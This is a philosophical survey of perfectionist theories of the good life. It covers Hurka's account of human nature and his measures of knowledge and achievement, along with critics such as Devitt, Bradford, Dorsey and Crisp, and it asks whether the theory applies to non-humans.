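A perfectionist could try using something weaker than an essence. Richard Boyd suggested that some kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism, though none is strictly necessary. Rationality might belong to the human cluster even though some humans lack it. Another idea comes from Michael Thompson's work on how we describe living things. "The bobcat breeds in spring" is true although some bobcats don't, and "human beings reason" might be true in the same way.

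Both suggestions handle infants and people who never reason better than Hurka's does. But it is equally true that human beings make fires, tell lies and get bad backs. The necessity requirement kept such traits out of human nature, so a perfectionist who drops it needs another way to exclude them. Thompson and his allies have one because, as von Kriegstein points out, they treat human nature as normative from the start, an assumption Hurka wanted to avoid.

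### Devitt's defence of essences

Michael Devitt rejects the majority view and holds that every species has an essence that is partly intrinsic and probably genetic, though ancestry may be part of it too. One of his arguments is that biologists often explain an organism's traits by saying what species it belongs to. An animal has a hump, for example, because it is an Arabian camel. Devitt thinks this explains the hump only if being an Arabian camel consists partly in having some intrinsic property.

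Devitt's other argument is that philosophers of biology have treated two questions as one. The first is what makes a group of organisms a species rather than a subspecies or a genus. The second is what makes a particular animal a member of a particular species, for example what makes a family's pet a dog rather than a wolf. He contends that the biologists' definitions answer only the first question. If he is right, they leave open whether the pet is a dog partly because of its genes.

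*Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* accepts that what makes a group a species and what makes an individual a member of one are different questions, and that the definitions primarily answer the first. But it concludes that Devitt's argument fails, because the answers are logically connected. To see how they could be connected, suppose that a group is a species only if it is an entire separately evolving lineage. We then couldn't exclude a puppy with two dog parents from the dogs for lacking a certain gene, because without the puppy the remaining dogs would not be an entire lineage. A definition of what makes a group a species would therefore limit what could make an individual a member.

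Even if Devitt is right that there is a partly intrinsic human essence, rationality would probably not be in it. Devitt's essences consist of underlying properties that explain the traits we observe, and rationality looks like one of those traits. It is like a camel's hump, which something else in the camel produces. A child whose brain was starved of oxygen before birth might have every gene in the human essence and yet never be able to reason.

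A perfectionist could reply that the essence includes a genetic basis for rationality, which the injured child also has. This reply covers infants too, but not people whose genes prevent them from reasoning. A larger problem is that studying physics develops a person's rationality, not the genes that helped produce it. To count this as developing human nature, the perfectionist would have to include the effects of the essence as well as the essence itself. Human genes presumably also produce wisdom teeth, so growing them would count as developing human nature too.

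Devitt's account would also exclude all non-human reasoners. If being human requires certain genes, then neither a machine nor an alien with a different biochemistry can be human, however well it thinks. If being human also requires human ancestry, then even aliens with the same genes as us are excluded.

### "Human" as the name of a kind of mind

Perhaps "human", when we ask about the human good, refers to a psychological kind of beings that can form far-reaching beliefs and plans. Hurka's defenders could say that he always meant this kind, not the biological species *Homo sapiens*. Rationality would then be essential to being human, and no discovery about our genes or ancestors could show otherwise.

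If humans are a kind defined by their psychology, anything with the right sort of mind could be human. Aliens who match us gene for gene would be human, and so would rational aliens with six legs and green blood. Whether a rational machine could be human depends on whether the kind also requires a living body. If it does, as Hurka's list suggests, the six-legged aliens might be human but the machine would not be. If only psychology matters, the machine could be human too, but Hurka could no longer count his physical property as essential, because a mind doesn't by itself require a heart or lungs.

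This interpretation also makes it harder to see why the essence matters. Members of a kind defined by rationality are rational by definition, whereas people had to discover that water is H2O. An individual could also leave the kind, as a bachelor does by marrying. A woman with advanced dementia would still exist but no longer be human in the psychological sense. She would also belong to many other kinds, such as animals and daughters. A perfectionist would have to explain why her good depends on the psychological kind rather than on one of these.

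### Responsible agents

In *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition* (2019), David Brink classes T. H. Green with Aristotle and John Stuart Mill as "normative perfectionists", who base their ideals on a normative conception of human nature that involves personality or agency. They are concerned with our nature as responsible agents rather than as members of a biological species.

A thirsty dog drinks, but a thirsty hiker can notice that she wants the water, ask whether she should leave it for an injured companion, and act on her answer. Green thought that this ability to stand back from a desire and judge it by some conception of the good makes us morally responsible. We can blame the hiker, but not the dog, for drinking all the water. Someone who asks how she ought to live is already deliberating as a morally responsible agent, so Brink and Green have some reason to look for her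 good in the capacities that make her one.

Facts about species can't refute this account, because it makes no claims about species. Someone who accepts it can agree with Kitcher that *Homo sapiens* has no rational essence. She can also agree that people who never reason are fully human, since she holds only that they are not responsible agents. This is more decent than calling them almost human, but the perfectionist principle still doesn't apply to them, so she needs another account of what is good in their lives.

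The account also changes which non-humans the theory covers. It would include any responsible agent, regardless of its ancestry or what it was made of. But being rational in Hurka's sense may not be enough. A machine might know a great deal about distant galaxies and carry out plans that take decades, but be unable to question the goals its makers gave it. It would have a great deal of what Hurka calls theoretical and practical rationality, but it could not do what the hiker does. An alien that knew much less but could ask whether it ought to want what it wants would be a better candidate for agency.

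Perfectionists who take this route may also have to revise the list of goods. A functioning body is useful to an agent but doesn't seem to be part of what makes her responsible. Knowledge clearly matters when she needs it to deliberate well, but it is less obvious why understanding prime numbers would make her better as an agent. The value of pure theory, which Hurka's list accounts for directly, would therefore need a separate argument.

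Other perfectionists also base their theories on something other than the species. Kauppinen, in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, replaces human nature with our "subjective nature", the capacities whose functioning defines who we are. Dale Dorsey, in *Prudential Perfectionism*, thinks the relevant kind is valuer, rather than human or agent.

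## How the theory measures knowledge, achievement and bodily excellence

Perfectionists have to explain what it is to develop a nature to a high degree, whether they start from the human species, from agents or from valuers. Hurka does this in chapters 7 to 10 of *Perfectionism*. In a lecture at Oxford thirty years later, Hurka (2024) kept the basic ideas, corrected some details and worked through several numerical examples. Most of the measure could apply to any being with beliefs and aims, but the part about the body could not.

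### Counting beliefs and aims

Hurka assumes that the value of a person's knowledge depends on how many truths she knows and how significant each one is. Hedonists similarly measure pleasure by the number of pleasures and their intensity. Someone who learns a new truth without forgetting an old one improves her state of mind, and someone who achieves one more aim likewise adds to her achievements.

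Knowledge and achievement have parallel measures because each involves a match between a mind and the world. A woman who knows that her roof leaks has matched her belief to the roof, and when she mends the roof, she makes it match her intention. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's summary of the lectures, the main difference between the two goods is the direction of the match.

It is hard to measure knowledge by counting truths, because everybody seems to know infinitely many. Anyone who knows that it is raining also knows that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Paris is in Peru, and so on. Hurka suggests sorting truths into a large but finite number of kinds, and giving little or no value to further truths of a kind the person already knows. The variety of a person's knowledge then matters most. He admits that these kinds are not found in nature. Defining them relies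 on the judgement that it is better to know varied truths, so even the counting is partly evaluative.

Hurka thinks that even trivial knowledge, such as the number of grains of sand on the beach at Coney Island, has value in itself, but so little that anyone who spent time acquiring it would almost always be neglecting something better. The alternative is to set a threshold of significance below which knowledge is worth nothing. But then knowing any number of truths just below the threshold would be worth less than knowing a single truth just above it, which Hurka finds hard to believe.

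### Justification and success

The measure also depends on what we count as one unit. In the 1993 book, Hurka considers attempts, attempts that deserve to succeed, successes, and deserved successes. Beliefs can similarly be justified, true, or both. As von Kriegstein notes, Hurka is somewhat tentative in concluding that the good is knowledge, and he doesn't worry at that stage about beliefs that are justified but true only by luck.

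Suppose a woman looks at a clock that stopped yesterday at three, and it happens to be three now. Her belief about the time is true and she has good reason for it, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. In the Oxford lectures, Hurka handles such cases by requiring that the fact that makes a belief true help explain why the person is justified in holding it. The woman's belief fails this condition because the clock would have shown three at any hour. For achievement, the explanation must go in the opposite direction, with the person's competence explaining her success. If a golfer lines up a putt well, but a gust carries the ball wide and a passing dog knocks it into the hole, sinking the putt is not her achievement.

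Beliefs that are not knowledge and efforts that fail still have some value. Hurka supposes, for illustration, that a justified but false belief is worth half as much as knowledge. Giving such beliefs some value seems sensible, since many of the best theories of the past were false. Ptolemy had good evidence that the planets circled the earth, and it would be odd if his astronomy were worth no more than a lucky guess or a superstition.

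Von Kriegstein argues that human nature can't explain why success adds value, but the measure can include success whether or not he is right. So far, nothing in the measure refers to human beings. Any creature that forms beliefs based on evidence can have justified beliefs and true beliefs, and any creature that acts on intentions can succeed or fail.

### Extent

Knowing a law of nature seems worth more than knowing a phone number. Hurka attributes the difference to the law's generality, following the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who rated knowledge of general principles above knowledge of isolated facts. The 1993 book calls the two forms of generality extent and dominance, and the lecture calls them intrinsic and relative generality.

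Extent is how far the content of a belief or aim stretches across times, objects and people. Knowledge of Newton's law of gravitation has more extent than knowledge of a dentist's phone number, because the law concerns every object with mass, at every time and place, while the number concerns one telephone in one town for a few years.

Hurka values extent because thinking about distant objects and past ages exercises rational powers that other animals lack, and because a belief about more of the world matches more of it. But extent can't count in proportion to the number of things a belief covers. If it did, a schoolboy who had learned one law about all atoms would have incomparably more valuable knowledge than a historian who had spent her life on the French Revolution. Hurka therefore holds that further extent adds less and less value, up to a limit. He also suspects that knowing about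 remote things, such as the composition of a distant star, has some value even when the truth covers very little. He is fairly confident that extent matters, but unsure how to define it exactly or how much weight to give it.

Aims have extent too. Someone who wants her town's river to stay clean for a century has a more extended aim than someone who wants a clean shirt. Hurka thinks this may be why Aristotle and others took political life as the best example of a practical life, since political leaders try to affect many people. Working with others also extends a person's aims, as when a choir singer tries to make the whole performance succeed and not just her own part. But beliefs can reach further than aims, because people know about galaxies but can't affect them.

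### Dominance

A belief's extent depends only on its content, while its dominance depends on how many of a person's other beliefs she has used it to explain. Someone who has memorised a law of physics but never applied it has a belief with great extent and no dominance. Hurka gives the opposite example of biologists who were studying how water temperature affected the different species in a small pond north of Toronto. Their subject was narrow, but they could connect a great many facts about it.

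This illustrative scoring rule is slightly simpler than Hurka's own. A belief gets one point for every belief it helps to explain, directly or through others. Suppose a student knows that the earth's axis is tilted, and uses this to explain why June brings summer to Sweden and winter to Chile. She uses the Swedish summer to explain why the lakes have thawed and the strawberries are ripe, and the Chilean winter to explain why the ski slopes are open and the vines are bare. Her belief about the axis helps to explain all six others, so it gets six points. The beliefs about the two seasons get two points each, and the remaining four get none because they explain none of the others. The total is 10, whereas seven unconnected beliefs would get 0.

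Larger trees of the same shape, in which each belief explains two others, score much more. Fifteen beliefs in four levels get 34 points, and 1,023 beliefs in ten levels get 8,194. Hurka uses the same points for explanation but adds one for each belief in its own right:

| Arrangement | Number of beliefs | Simplified rule | Hurka's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| One belief explains the other six | 7 | 6 | 13 |
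| Three levels, each belief explaining two | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Four levels, each belief explaining two | 15 | 34 | 49 |
| Ten levels, each belief explaining two | 1,023 | 8,194 | 9,217 |
| Unconnected | 1,023 | 0 | 1,023 |

Hurka gives the totals for seven beliefs, and the other totals come from applying his rule to more beliefs. The two rules differ on whether isolated facts have any value, but under both, a new fact is worth more to someone who can explain it more fully. A fact added beneath the lowest level of the three-level tree adds three points for explanation, one for each belief above it, and one added beneath the ten-level tree adds ten.

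A mistake at the top of a tree doesn't lower the score of the knowledge below it. If the student's belief about the earth's axis and her beliefs about what it explained were false but justified, Hurka would give the axis belief half of its seven points, and her total would fall from 17 to 13.5. If these beliefs were also unjustified, the axis belief would get no points, but the other six beliefs would keep their ten.

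Hurka attaches no importance to these particular numbers, and the simplified rule that produces them has a flaw. If the student's seven beliefs formed a single chain, with each explaining only the next, they would get 21 points, more than twice as many as the tree. She could then improve her score by splitting one explanation into smaller steps. A better rule would have to reward breadth as well as depth. Hurka partly does this by giving more value to a belief that explains truths of different kinds. Newton's theory, for example, accounted for the motions of the planets and of bodies on earth, which people had thought were separate. Hurka also gives more value to precise knowledge, so it is better to know that objects near the ground accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared than to know only that the figure is between eight and twelve.

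A law of physics outranks any one phone number because it has far greater extent and a physicist can use it to explain the tides, the orbits of moons and the weight of everyday objects, whereas the number explains nothing. A long list of phone numbers is a harder case, because on Hurka's simple rule twenty unconnected numbers would be worth 20, more than the student's 17 for understanding the seasons. The division of truths into kinds prevents this. If each new phone number were worth half as much as the one before, even an endless list could not be worth more than two. Without some discount of this sort, a life spent memorising a telephone directory would score very highly. The measure therefore depends heavily on the judgement that variety is better, as well as on the structure of a person's beliefs.

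### Projects and whims

Aims also form hierarchies, but here the lower aims are means to the higher ones, as the doctor's wells were a means to ridding her district of disease. As with beliefs, Hurka gives a person one point for each aim she achieves and another for every aim she achieves as a means to it.

A life's project scores well on this measure because so many other aims serve it. Suppose a woman spends four years opening a school. She spends two years raising money and two putting up the building, with one smaller task each year. She has seven aims in all but pursues only three at a time: the school, the current stage and the current task. A second woman completes a different project each year, also with one stage and one task. If dominance depended only on what each woman was doing at the time, every year would earn three points for the main aim, two for the stage and one for the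 task. Both women would get six points a year and 24 in total.

Hurka counts all the means to an aim, no matter when the person pursues them, so that the first woman's life gets credit for its greater unity. The school is then worth seven points every year, the current stage three and the current task one, which makes 11 a year and 44 in total. The woman with four projects gets 24, and a woman who followed three unconnected whims each year would get 12. Hurka's own total for a structure like the first woman's is 68, because he counts all seven aims in every period, not just the three the person is pursuing at the time.

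On this view, what someone does later can add to the value of what she did earlier. When the first woman hangs the last door, her first year of work toward building the school becomes more valuable than it would have been otherwise. Hurka doubts that knowledge works the same way. It is hard to believe that someone understands more today because of an explanation she has forgotten, or one that won't occur to her until next year.

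The measure doesn't imply that everyone should have one great project. Hurka contrasts B. B. King, who played the blues in much the same way throughout his career, with artists such as Picasso and Bob Dylan, who kept changing their style. Changing may have helped them make better individual works, and the complexity of each work could compensate for the lack of unity between them. Having a huge number of means to an end also adds very little if they are all alike, as when an assembly-line worker tightens a thousand bolts to earn a day's pay.

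Efficiency is harder to fit in, because skilled people often reach an aim in fewer steps than beginners do. Hurka replies that an elegant act often serves several aims at once. Characters in Henry James's novels, for instance, find words that convey exactly what they mean and also avoid hurting anyone. An act could therefore gain value from the number of aims it serves as well as the number that serve it. Hurka isn't sure how to combine the two ideas, and without a way to do so, someone who takes nine steps where three would do may score higher than someone who takes three. He could say that needless steps show a lack of competence, but competence would then have to include economy, which the points for complexity seem to discourage.

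### Measures that ignore content

Extent and dominance are formal measures, meaning they don't depend on what a belief or aim is about. Hurka argues that a theory based on rationality requires formal measures. As he points out, understanding car engines, a friend's personality or the popular music of the 1960s can therefore be valuable. He holds that understanding pleasure is no better than understanding pain, whereas Aristotle at one point held that the best knowledge is knowledge of the best things.

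Achievements don't need worthwhile aims either. A ball being in a hole has no value, and the rules of golf forbid the easiest way of getting it there, which is to carry it. Hurka takes this analysis of games from Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper*. Yet people who play golf well seem to achieve something, so the value must lie in how they do it.

A man who carries out an intricate plan to torture thousands of people does well by the formal measure. Hurka sees two possible answers to this problem. One is that the achievement is good but the man's viciousness is a greater evil. This may be hard to guarantee, because a larger atrocity usually takes more planning and so counts as a larger achievement. The other is that an evil aim cancels the value of achieving it, which is easier to believe but means the measure is not fully formal.

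The measures are formal, so they don't refer to the human species. A truth about all objects has the same extent whoever believes it, and the student's seven beliefs would form the same tree in any other mind. Hurka does refer to humans when he argues for the measures, often remarking that other animals lack the powers in question. He reasons that if human lives can have value that animals' lives lack, some property that we have and they lack must account for it. But, as in his definition of human nature, he attaches no importance to these powers being unique to us.

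The division of truths into kinds is less clearly independent of us. A wine merchant distinguishes many kinds of taste, and a dog, if it could classify, might distinguish many more kinds of smell. Whichever one's list of kinds we used, we would find more variety in that one's knowledge. Hurka's rule doesn't mention humans, but it doesn't settle whose list to use.

### Bodily excellence

None of these measures works for the body. A heart isn't about anything, so it has no extent, and lungs don't explain a liver. If the physical part of human nature consists of the systems that keep a human body alive, then physical excellence consists in those systems working well, and what counts as working well depends on the kind of body. A resting pulse of forty is a sign of fitness in a cyclist, but in a mouse it would mean something was badly wrong.

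A perfectionist could try to remove the reference to human bodies by saying that it is good for any living thing's vital systems to work well. A trout's gills could then count, as a woman's lungs do. But the perfectionist would be judging each by the standard of its own kind, and could compare them only by what percentage of its own maximum each reached. Hurka objected to Kraut that such percentages can't rank beings of different kinds.

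A perfectionist could instead measure all bodies on the same scales, such as speed or the weight they can lift. Then an ordinary horse would have more physical excellence than any sprinter. Some perfectionists might accept this, but they would have to give up the idea that the sprinter's excellence lies in developing a *human* body.

Much of what people admire in athletes isn't purely physical. A marathon runner plans her training over years and paces herself over hours, and the measure of aims already covers both. This leaves less for a separate bodily excellence to explain, which may be one reason to accept the claim in Hurka's book that physical perfection is worth less than either theoretical or practical rationality, and that those two are worth roughly the same.

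### Combining the three in one life

A person can't develop every excellence fully, so the theory needs a way to compare a gain in one with a loss in another. It could give one excellence strict priority, so that the smallest amount of it outweighs any amount of the others. If knowledge had strict priority over bodily excellence, learning one more phone number would be worth losing a leg. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, rejects such priority in general, because whatever makes something good at all also seems to make it good enough to outweigh other goods sometimes.

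Constant trade-offs are more moderate. For example, one unit of knowledge might always be worth two units of physical excellence. Hurka points out that this doesn't strictly show that knowledge is the greater good, because the ratio depends on how large we make the units. If we made the unit of physical excellence four times larger, one unit of knowledge would be worth only half a unit of it, although neither good would have changed. So when Hurka ranks the body below the mind, he has to be making the practical claim that most people should usually give more of their time to knowledge and achievement, or prefer them when they conflict with physical excellence.

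If goods trade off at a constant rate, a very large amount of one can also make up for having none of another. Hurka (2019) raises this worry about adding pleasure to the perfectionist goods, since impressive enough knowledge might then compensate for a life with no pleasure. The same could happen among the perfectionist goods, so that a brilliant scholar who never carried out a plan could have as good a life as someone who was both learned and active.

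Hurka's solution is balancing, in which the value of gaining more of one excellence, relative to another, depends on how much of each the person already has. Hurka (1987), in *The Well-Rounded Life*, represents this with indifference graphs, which economists use to show equally valuable combinations of goods as points on the same line. The lines are straight when trade-offs are constant but bend under balancing, because someone who already has plenty of knowledge would need a great deal more of it to make up for losing a little achievement.

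As an invented example, suppose the value of a life is the square root of its knowledge plus the square root of its achievement. A life with 50 units of each is worth about 14.1, while a life with 100 units of knowledge and no achievement is worth only 10. For someone with 81 units of knowledge and 9 of achievement, another unit of achievement adds about three times as much value as another unit of knowledge. The value doesn't depend on how the person came to have either.

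Critics object that balancing encourages people to dabble. A woman who divides her time equally between mathematics and politics may be mediocre at both. With 20 units of knowledge and 20 of achievement, her life would be worth about 8.9 on the same formula, less than the 10 she could have reached with mathematics alone. But if she gave most of her time to mathematics and a little to politics, she might reach 80 units of knowledge and 5 of achievement, for a value of about 11.2. Hurka concludes that most of us should specialise, but only moderately. Doing several things has drawbacks, but ideas from one pursuit can also help with another. His book also applies balancing within a single excellence, so someone who knows a lot of physics may gain more from learning a little history than from learning more physics.

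The balancing rule refers only to amounts of goods, but the advice to specialise moderately depends on facts about human life, such as how long it takes to become good at something. If people lived for a thousand years, they could master mathematics, then politics, then the violin, and under the same rule they should specialise much less.

Other accounts of the well-rounded life mention the species directly. *Problems for Perfectionism* distinguishes two rationales that Antti Kauppinen gives for caring about how a person has used her capacities in the past. The first is that a life is better if each capacity has a period in which it excels. The second is that our species has a natural rhythm, and it is better for us to exercise certain capacities at certain times of life. The first rationale could apply to anything with several capacities, but the second would have to be worked out again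 for a species that aged differently or didn't age at all.

### Bradford on effort

Hurka measures an achievement by the structure of the person's aims, regardless of the effort it took to reach them, whereas Gwen Bradford's account makes effort central. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that ends in a product. Climbing to the top of Everest is an achievement, but flying there by helicopter isn't. The competence requirement rules out lucky accidents but allows some luck, as in the discovery of penicillin.

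Bradford explains the value of achievement by adding the will to the perfectionist's list of capacities. She thinks earlier writers overlooked it, though we exercise it whenever we make an effort. An achievement develops two central human capacities at once, because acting competently exercises reason and doing something difficult exercises the will. Bradford also holds that exercising the two together in one activity is worth more than exercising them separately, so running a mile without any plan and then idly solving a puzzle would be worth less than a single achievement that uses both.

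How difficult a task is depends on who is doing it. Tying shoelaces isn't an achievement for most people, but Bradford thinks it is one for a man with only one arm. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) discusses another of Bradford's examples, in which two writers produce equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones has achieved more, because he had to overcome more.

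Talent makes no difference to what Bradford calls the essential value of an achievement, the value it has just by being difficult, competent and unified. If two songwriters try equally hard, their achievements have equal essential value, even if one writes beautiful songs and the other dull ones. Hirji points out that a child's solution to a simple equation might be no less an achievement than a great mathematician's new proof. This view is attractively egalitarian, but it implies that someone who finds things easy achieves less by doing them.

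Hurka presses this point with Bradford's own example of a virtuoso who effortlessly plays a violin piece that few others can manage. Bradford can count acquiring the skill as an achievement, because the years of practice took effort. But her view gives the virtuoso little reason to use the skill once he has it, and he would do better to start learning something he is bad at. More generally, skill lets people do the same things with less effort or more complex things with the same effort, and on her view neither makes what they do more valuable. Bradford could reply that a better player exercises more reason, which also has value. This reply is plausible, but it makes value depend on the complexity of the performance as well as the effort, which brings her view much closer to Hurka's.

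Bradford objects to relying on complexity because carrying on a conversation in English is extremely complex but, she says, isn't an achievement. Hurka thinks it is a significant achievement, although it doesn't usually make one person's life better than another's because nearly everyone can do it. Similarly, if all lives contained some minimum of pleasure, that pleasure would still be good. He doesn't deny that effort may have some value of its own, but he claims that an account based only on effort misses the value of doing something complex, whether or not it is hard for the person.

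Bradford can also say that the virtuoso's piece is difficult for violinists in general, so in some contexts we can rightly call his performance an achievement. But a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a problem with this answer. A poet might write superb short poems in bursts of inspiration, without trying and without having practised much. Her poems would be difficult for most writers, but she hardly exercises her will in writing them, and on Bradford's theory the value of an achievement comes from actually exercising the will.

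Judging difficulty by what is hard for others would also make the measure depend on species again. Comparing a violinist with other violinists would in practice mean comparing her with other humans, and a piece might count as difficult only because human fingers are slow. Effort needs no such comparison, because how hard someone is trying depends on her and the task. This is true even if the will is on Bradford's list because it is characteristic of humans.

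Taken strictly, then, Bradford's account implies that a being who found everything easy would achieve less, however much it did. Critics of genetic enhancement similarly argue that it could diminish people's achievements. Wongsamut (2025), in *Ethics of Genetic Enhancement and Diminished Achievements*, links this argument to Bradford's account and defends the account against three objections. An enhanced climber who found Everest easy would achieve less by climbing it than an ordinary climber would. But she could attempt a harder mountain, and if that took all her strength, she would have lost nothing. Only a being that found every possible task easy would run out of difficult things to do, and even its competent activities would exercise reason.

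Difficulty doesn't always seem to add value. Bradford accepts that washing clothes by hand in a basin would have some value as an achievement, and compares it to baking bread or brewing beer when the shops sell better versions. We seldom have reason to do it because we have better things to do. Hirji has a more troubling example, adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William, who has an education and time to write, produces masterpieces. Judith has housework, a forced marriage and people who ridicule her writing, and she produces middling sonnets. If Judith had to try harder, then on this theory her achievement has more essential value than William's, and more than if she had been free to write great poetry. Hirji thinks this misses how injustice prevented her from developing her talent.

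Hirji proposes that an achievement should instead test the limit of one of the person's capacities, which need not be the will. Creative capacities may need a good product to be fully exercised, and some highly developed skills are at their best when used without effort. On this view, the virtuoso gets credit for playing easily if the piece is near the limit of what he can do. The standard is still relative to the agent, because a piece that tests one violinist's abilities may be far below the limit of another's. A being with vast abilities would therefore get little credit for playing a piece that tests a human violinist, whereas Hurka would give them the same credit if their aims had the same extent and structure.

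## Whose development counts as good: three readings of the principle

We can measure a being's knowledge without implying that its knowledge is good, just as we can measure a tree's height without supposing that taller trees have better lives. Whether a high score makes a non-human's life better depends on the perfectionist principle.

### The three principles

The human-only, own-kind and capacity readings all have the same structure. If a being x belongs to a certain group, it is good that x develops certain properties, and better the more x develops them. The readings differ only in who belongs to the group and whose nature, if any, supplies the properties:

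| Reading | Principle |
|---|---|
| Human-only | For every x, if x is human, it is good that x develops the properties in human nature. |
| Own-kind | For every x and every kind K, if x is a K, it is good that x develops the properties in the nature of Ks. |
| Capacity | For every x, if x has the capacity for rationality, it is good that x develops that capacity. |

Suppose an alien astronomer belongs to a species whose members are essentially rational and essentially able to sense magnetic fields. On a measure like Hurka's, she has 300 units of knowledge, and no member of her species could have more than 1,000. A human astronomer has 60 units, and no human could have more than 100.

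The human-only principle implies nothing about the alien, because she isn't human. The capacity principle implies that her knowledge is good and that she has five times as much of it as the human, but not that her magnetic sense is good. The own-kind principle implies that both her knowledge and her magnetic sense are worth developing.

On the own-kind reading, the principle determines which properties count but not the units for measuring them, so comparing the two astronomers requires a further choice. The alien is ahead by 300 to 60 if we count knowledge, but the human is ahead by 60 per cent to 30 if we judge each by what her kind can achieve. If Hurka's objection to Kraut is right, though, we can't infer from these percentages that the human has the better life.

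The own-kind principle implies the human-only principle, which we get by replacing K with "human". A defender of the human-only reading can therefore accept everything the own-kind principle implies about people without accepting what it implies about other kinds. The capacity principle agrees with the other two that an ordinary person's reasoning is worth developing, so we can decide which of the three to accept only by considering unusual cases.

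### Only humans

Hurka's wording mostly fits the human-only reading. His book starts from "the good human life" and describes human nature as the properties that "make humans humans". In his 2021 encyclopedia article, he traces the human goods to "our shared human nature". Von Kriegstein's formal version of the principle begins "If a human being".

Haji's summary is less clear. It attributes two claims to Hurka, one about value and the other a moral principle about what to promote. Only the moral principle mentions all humans. The claim about value is that developing the properties that constitute human nature is intrinsically good, and it doesn't specify whose development. Taken literally, it would cover an alien who had one of those properties. This is weak evidence for a wider reading, though, since someone writing about the human good has little reason to explicitly exclude aliens in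 every sentence.

There is a reasonable case for restricting the principle to humans. Someone who asks how she should live doesn't need to know what is good for a cat. Hurka's evidence, from imagined cases and explanations of behaviour, also concerns humans. Dorsey points out that even if human nature determines what is good for humans, it doesn't follow that cat nature determines what is good for cats.

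L. W. Sumner would consider such a theory incomplete because it leaves out nonhuman animals. Visak and Balcombe (2013), in *The Applicability of the Self-Fulfillment Account of Welfare to Nonhuman Animals*, quote his remark that when he says an ear infection is bad for his cat, he seems to be using the same concept of welfare that he uses for his friends. But an incomplete theory can still be right about what it covers, and Hurka can add that his subject is the good life rather than welfare.

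#### The Neanderthals

Dorsey's charge of arbitrariness is more serious, because it also challenges what the theory implies about people. Dorsey is a human, but also a philosopher, a biped, an omnivore and a fan of the Kansas City Royals baseball team. Presumably nobody thinks his good consists in excelling as a Royals fan. A perfectionist therefore needs to explain why being human matters more than belonging to these other categories, and Dorsey finds that Aristotle and Hurka just stipulate that it does.

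To test whether it matters, Dorsey imagines that the Neanderthals never died out and went on evolving alongside *Homo sapiens*. The two species talk, trade and cooperate, and over time they come to live in the same societies, learn from each other and form lasting friendships. No significant differences in intellect or language remain between them. In the modern world they live together as people of different races do now, except that they can't have children together.

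Dorsey argues that, on the traditional theory, what is good for a person in this world depends crucially on her species. Humans flourish by developing human nature and Neanderthals by developing Neanderthal nature, so the two have fundamentally different goods. Dorsey finds this absurd. Someone's species might matter to her when she is choosing a partner, but it could hardly give her a different kind of good from her neighbour's.

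Suppose a human and a Neanderthal in this world spend ten years proving a theorem together. On the human-only reading, the theory implies that the work is part of a good life for the human but implies nothing about the Neanderthal. It is hard to see what could justify the difference, since they did the same work with the same abilities.

The case is less damaging to the own-kind reading than Dorsey suggests. If Neanderthals, too, essentially have working bodies and both kinds of rationality, human and Neanderthal natures contain nearly the same properties. The mathematicians would have slightly different standards of physical fitness, but the theorem would count as an excellence in both their lives.

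This result depends on rationality being essential to both species. In Dorsey's story, the match in intellect comes from long social contact, so early Neanderthals may not have been able to reason as humans did. If early Neanderthals lacked rationality, it is not essential to their species. The own-kind principle would then imply that proving the theorem develops the human's nature but not the Neanderthal's, and Dorsey's objection would apply in full.

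Dorsey also compares nomads with settled peoples. One could say that the good of nomads consists in travel, distance and small mobile communities, and that of settled people in security, permanent shelter and roots. Dorsey doesn't believe this, but thinks it is no more arbitrary than distinguishing human from non-human goods. Travelling and settling are both ways of developing human nature, but that doesn't explain why the nomad's good is to develop her human nature rather than her nature as a nomad.

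A perfectionist might say that being human is more fundamental. Dorsey asks whether this means metaphysically, biologically, conceptually, or in its importance for the good, which is the point at issue. Hurka can partly answer this, because a nomad could settle down and still exist but probably couldn't stop being human and still exist. But she probably couldn't stop being an animal either, so this answer rules out being a nomad or a baseball fan as fundamental without singling out being human.

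### Each being by the standard of its kind

Dorsey gives a general formula for perfectionism, "the good for an x is flourishing as an x", where flourishing means exercising the characteristic capacities of an x with excellence. This explains why playing and catching birds might be good for a cat, while friendships and successful projects are good for its owner. Fletcher similarly describes the aim as finding one abstract recipe that determines what is good for any entity. The formula applies to humans in the same way as to everything else, but it is incomplete until we specify x.

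The environmental philosopher Robin Attfield reads the principle in terms of species, so a creature's good includes developing the essential capacities of its species. Crisp's *Perfectionism and Hedonism* quotes his account of these capacities as the potentials that most members of a species must have for it to be recognisable as that species. Creatures that resembled pigs but flew instead of walking and trotting would not be pigs, so walking is part of a pig's good. Essential capacities don't have to be unique to one species. For humans, Attfield includes health, growth, the senses, practical rationality, memory, the emotions, meaningful work, autonomy, self-respect, friendship and the appreciation of beauty.

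Because Attfield requires only that most members have these potentials, someone who will never reason can still be fully human. Unlike Hurka, he doesn't need to call her "almost-human". But the good of her kind then includes something she can't do, and it isn't obvious that this standard helps us judge what is good in her life.

Attfield's account also implies that plants have a good of their own. Crisp replies by imagining a soul in heaven who has to choose between two lives on earth. One is an oyster's life of ten years, with only a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. The other is a plant's life, which has no experiences but can last as long as the soul likes. Many people will think the plant's life isn't worth choosing, however long it lasts. This is a good objection if flourishing is supposed to benefit the plant. It doesn't refute someone who holds only that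 the plant is an excellent plant, but it raises the question of why anybody should promote such excellence.

Crisp also asks at what level we should classify a being. Zoologists usually treat pigs as a genus, not a species. If Attfield's flying animals could mate with ordinary pigs, we might well decide that they were pigs after all. If they couldn't, and also had an odd number of toes, they would belong to a different order of mammals. Crisp doubts that we need one account of flourishing for even-toed animals and another for odd-toed ones. Similarly, a woman is a human, a primate and a mammal. Her good would differ somewhat under each classification, and we can't choose among them on zoological grounds alone.

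#### Comparing different kinds

Even if each being's kind is clear, the own-kind reading may not let us compare lives across kinds. In *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, Groll and Lott observe that excellent eyesight for a mouse would be poor eyesight for a hawk. Lacking wings is a defect in a pigeon but not in a hedgehog. In *Humanism*, Kieran Setiya claims more generally that different kinds share no common standard of flourishing.

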